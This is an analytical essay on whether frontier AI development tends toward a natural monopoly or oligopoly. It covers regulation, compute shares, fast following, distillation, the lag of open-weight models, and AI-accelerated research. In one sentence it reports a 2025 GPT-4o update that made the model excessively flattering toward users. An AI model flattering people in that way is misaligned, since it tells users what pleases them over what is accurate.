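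Suppose competition pushes each firm's fixed cost up to a tenth of the market, so that F = 0.1S. With a gross margin of 50%, the formula becomes n ≤ 0.5S/(0.1S). S cancels out, so the market has room for up to five firms whether it is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion.

Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated in industries that advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but concentration stayed high even in large markets when firms advertised heavily, as in breakfast cereals and soft drinks. His theory predicts a minimum level of concentration, but not that one firm will win.

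How well this theory applies to AI depends on whether customers will switch to a better product and whether quality comes mainly from fixed spending rather than a higher cost per unit. Frontier AI seems to meet the first condition, given how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models. It meets the second only partly, since extra research improves a model for every user at once but a larger model also costs more to run. The theory is weaker for customers content with last year's quality, because a fast follower can match an earlier product at much lower cost.

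Sutton's theory thus makes a lasting group of a few large developers more plausible than a single monopolist or a crowded market. In interview notes titled *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania also discusses a "natural oligopoly" as an alternative to a natural monopoly.

### Whether to regulate

Utility regulation lets one firm serve a market and controls what it charges. With Goldstein and Salib's numbers, charging only the marginal cost would bring in $5 billion and leave the $1 billion of training unpaid, so a regulator would normally allow the firm to collect at least the full $6 billion. Under cost-plus regulation, the firm recovers its costs and a set profit, which gives it little reason to economise. A price cap lets the firm keep whatever it saves, but it may save money by making the service worse.

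In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought the most advanced developers might need regulation of this kind, with rules on prices, quality and equal access. Narechania wanted to use it against intrusive data collection and discrimination as well as high prices. Narechania and Sitaraman add other tools, including separating businesses at different layers of the supply chain, making products work together, and providing AI services through the government (public options).

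Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now, even if AI proves to be a natural monopoly. Because experts disagree about which research will succeed, Goldstein and Salib want many companies to make large bets, most of which will fail. They draw on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, to argue that innovation is strongest when firms face real competition but can still profit from their discoveries. They suggest that today's market may be near that balance, but they don't measure where the balance lies.

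The objection is strongest against price regulation. A regulator can check roughly what a power line should cost. To set a fair price for AI, it would also have to decide how many experiments customers should pay for, and therefore how good next year's model should be. If it allowed too little for experiments, the model would improve more slowly, and nobody would see the discoveries it had prevented.

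They are also sceptical of public options, because a government developer would compete for the same scarce engineers and chips and might displace private investment. But they would support a state project with a specific goal that companies neglect. They see a tension between regulating a single supplier and paying for new rivals, though a government could do both at different layers, for example by controlling the terms of access to cloud computing while encouraging new model developers.

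The dispute is partly about when to intervene. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than reopening it later. They report that many competition officials admitted missing or underestimating the forces that made today's large technology companies dominant. Narechania and Sitaraman add that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves politically. The International Center for Law & Economics counters in *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* that, several years into the boom, neither lasting market power nor demonstrable harm has appeared. That is good evidence about the market so far, but the history of digital platforms makes it less reassuring about the future.

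Legal scholars also disagree about what the term should cover. McNish (2026) complains that natural monopoly has become a "unicorn", describable in theory but absent from the real world, and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate a product as one. The purely cost-based definition, by contrast, is too broad. It would include every novel, because the average cost of a copy falls as more are sold.

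Some rules do not require settling the definition. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing a principle from American utility law: similar customers should pay the same price for similar service. A regulator could enforce this without estimating F or judging how good the next model should be, and it would protect businesses whether they depend on a monopolist or on one of three large developers.

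## Whether the leading developers' compute keeps rivals behind

A market with room for several large developers could still end up with one if that developer had so much more compute that nobody else's models were worth buying. No company was close to that position at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute then operating. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose what people see on social media.

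### Who uses the world's AI compute

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that this was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and got a similar answer from OpenAI's cloud spending. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

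The estimate could be too high or too low. If the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment, OpenAI had up to 30% less compute than estimated. But the figure probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add 25%. The numbers for Google and Meta are rougher. They owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI could only guess that their frontier AI divisions used about half of what the companies owned. Google owned about a quarter of the world total, yet Google DeepMind, its AI division, may have had no more compute than OpenAI.

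OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers two firms that together hold 20% of the world's compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold. Their share would rise by a third each year, reaching 0.2 × (4/3)⁵, or about 84%, after five years. Seven months later it would pass 100%, so these growth rates can't both last that long. To keep growing fourfold once they had most of the chips, the two firms would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

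Even in that scenario, everyone else would have about 38 times as much compute as the whole world had at the start. They could easily train today's models, but they might not be able to match the newest ones, because the two leaders would have more than five times as much compute as all their rivals combined.

A developer doesn't need to own the compute it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both. Anthropic's deal with xAI covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Together, the two sites had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so xAI was letting a competitor use more than half of that capacity, though it also planned a large expansion of Colossus 2.

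Anthropic could afford the deal because its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. Compute may help a developer make better models, but revenue from better models also pays for compute, so a developer's large share of the world's chips is partly a result of its success. A newcomer can also rent compute instead of building a data centre, although in a shortage it has to bid against Anthropic.

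### The case that leads are short

Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. By then, Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and computing power.

Some argue that compute gives leading developers only a short lead because of fast following, in which rivals match a leader's earlier product soon afterwards at much lower cost. They give two reasons. Training methods improve so quickly that the cost of reaching a given quality halves about every eight months, and under the scaling law, large differences in compute produce small differences in performance.

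Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its training run cost just over $5 million, and it was much better than GPT-4. They say it arrived a year after GPT-4, but the gap was 21 months. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million. If costs halve every eight months, a run that cost that much in March 2023 would have cost about $6.5 million by December 2024. V3's training cost was therefore roughly in line with the general trend, perhaps somewhat better given the model's higher quality.

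The $5 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 training run leaves out the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figures leave out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about the same price. That is a good answer for a company that wants a model like V3, but one that wants to keep following the leaders must pay for research every year.

V3 was also further behind than its scores suggest. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave it 94.1 on a combination of four tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was already seven months old. Such a delay matters commercially, because a developer six months behind is matching older models that bring Anthropic less than a fifth of its revenue. That developer still limits what Anthropic can charge for new models, since some customers would settle for an older one if the price difference were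 large enough.

Market evidence from 2023 and 2024 also supports Goldstein and Salib's view. According to Korinek and Vipra, ChatGPT and the Microsoft products that ran on OpenAI's models received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind received 7%. Within a year, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

Matching the original GPT-4 was no longer enough to compete at the top. On the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used, OpenAI's latest model would have beaten the original GPT-4 in about 71% of comparisons. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals. Korinek and Vipra noticed that it had repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place. If OpenAI already had those improvements ready, comparing released models made its rivals look closer than they were.

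### Whether ingenuity can replace compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways for such companies to make up for a tenfold disadvantage: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if everyone becomes twice as efficient.

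Epoch AI expects the companies with the most compute to find new methods at least as quickly as the others. Testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute at larger scale. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Developers with less compute do have some advantages, because the shortage pushes them to invent efficient methods and risky ideas cost less to try in small training runs.

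Rivals can copy a leading developer's advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, some with several times less training compute. However, a new training run might take three months even if the copier knows exactly what to do, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

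Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the followers most. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 72.6% on a difficult high-school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%. Distillation doesn't take much data, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

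Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes followers several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. The evidence is patchy, and the gains vary widely between tests. Distilled models tend to do worse on skills they weren't trained for. Leaders can also keep their best models private, which would leave followers to learn from weaker ones.

This conclusion is compatible with fast following. Epoch AI asks whether a company with a tenth of the compute can equal the leader today, while Goldstein and Salib ask how soon it can match what the leader has already released. A rough calculation connects the two questions by converting a compute gap into a time lag. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a rival that still has G times less effective compute is where the leader was log G / log g years ago.

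| Assumption | Remaining gap (G) | Leader's yearly growth (g) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of compute matters | 10 | 4 | 20 months |
| Methods also halve the compute needed every eight months, and everyone gets them | 10 | 11.3 | 11 months |
| Followers also save a factor of four through distillation | 2.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 months |

The last row is not a precise prediction, because four is only one reading of "several times". But it shows how a rival can remain far behind in compute and still trail the leader by only a few months. If the compute gap stays tenfold and nothing else changes, the lag stays the same.

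### How far behind open-weight models are

Most measured lags fall in this range. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, and at four months in May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Amazon is one of the world's largest cloud providers, so owning a great deal of compute evidently does not guarantee a better model.

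The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gave four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Each organisation ran its own tests, so the difference in their figures doesn't show that the lag grew.

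The spread exists partly because developers can tune their models to published tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. A customer with unusual work may therefore notice a larger gap than the headline figure.

A single release can also change the lag by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's scores, finds that the gap was widest, at nearly ten months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The 17-benchmark analysis finds that the gap was narrowest around the release of DeepSeek's R1, a month later. So a change from four months to three is too small to show that followers are catching up.

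### Whether users' data widens the lead

Some argue that leads will grow because users supply data. A popular product collects more questions and reactions, its developer uses them to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Narechania argued that the first company in a market gets recent, relevant data from real customers before any competitor does. This resembles a network effect, except that users benefit from one another only when the developer trains on their data.

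Korinek and Vipra think this loop exists but is weaker than it was for search engines and social networks, because language models don't improve mainly through user data. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each batch of data adds much less than the one before. They worry more about inertia, since people who are used to one product may not try a better one.

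Goldstein and Salib go further and call user data almost irrelevant to current methods. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Progress then depends on good problems and good virtual environments, which engineers can build without customers. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI had to deal with the problem publicly.

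This weakens the argument from data, but size is still an advantage. Building environments is a fixed cost, and generating millions of attempts takes compute. A large developer can spread both costs over more customers.

User data may also be becoming useful again. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on users' feedback. When an AI agent does a real programming job, for example, the developer may be able to see whether the code worked and whether the customer kept it. The developer of an open-weight model gets no such data from people who run the model privately. Goldstein and Salib also accept that user data could matter more as models learn practical jobs that are hard to simulate.

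### Whether AI speeds up its own development

Korinek and Vipra's most serious concern is an "intelligence feedback loop". AI models already do much of the programming for building new models. A developer with better models than its rivals can therefore improve the next generation faster, which gives it a larger advantage in the generation after that. The lead keeps growing as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its developer ends up with a large monopoly.

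The loop requires AI to speed up the leader's research more than everyone else's, even though rivals can rent or download good models for their own programming. The leader's advantage comes from models it has not released and from having enough compute to run many copies of them.

Late in 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed evidence so far in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

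Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," so it evidently believes rivals could copy something valuable.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. That explanation supports the idea that compute matters, but not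 the feedback loop.

A month later, DeepMind's new head gave a different account, crediting Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. The speed-up may have begun after Google collected its data, or the new head may have meant something Google did not measure. An executive's explanation is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the recovery shows that a company with Google's resources can come back after falling behind.

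The contrast between Anthropic and Google is what the loop would predict if Anthropic were pulling away. Open-weight models provide another test. If their developers had kept to the old pace after October 2025 while the leader moved twice as fast, their lag would have grown from three months to about eight and a half by December 2026. Raschka found a lag of about three months. The followers may have sped up too, with help from AI or from the leaders' published models. Or the leaders may be keeping their largest gains in unreleased models, which these comparisons leave out. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 and Raschka's for 2026 use different scores, but a change of five months should still be noticeable.

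### Why a lasting lead would matter beyond the market

Korinek and Vipra think a monopoly in AI could be much more serious than one in an ordinary product. OpenAI and several other developers aim to build artificial general intelligence, which Korinek and Vipra define as AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. With suitable machines, such a system could do almost any job, so the market for AI models would become the whole economy. A company that controlled the supply could greatly disadvantage anyone it excluded. Korinek and Vipra expect its power to extend into social and political life around the world, and see competition policy as a check on that power as well as on prices.

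To slow the feedback loop, they suggest requiring developers to share research results and giving outsiders early access to the best models. These measures would help rivals catch up, but they might also spread dangerous capabilities. Korinek and Vipra accept that governments may have to give up some competition if the risks become severe enough. Sharing would also weaken the incentive to do the research, as Anthropic's redactions suggest.

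Competition might not prevent concentrated power. Goldstein and Salib imagine a $672 trillion world economy in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Price competition keeps them from overcharging customers and holds their profit margins to 1%, so each makes $100 billion in profit, about as much as the most successful technology companies today. Together they do about 6% of the world's work, and Goldstein and Salib still describe them as immensely powerful.
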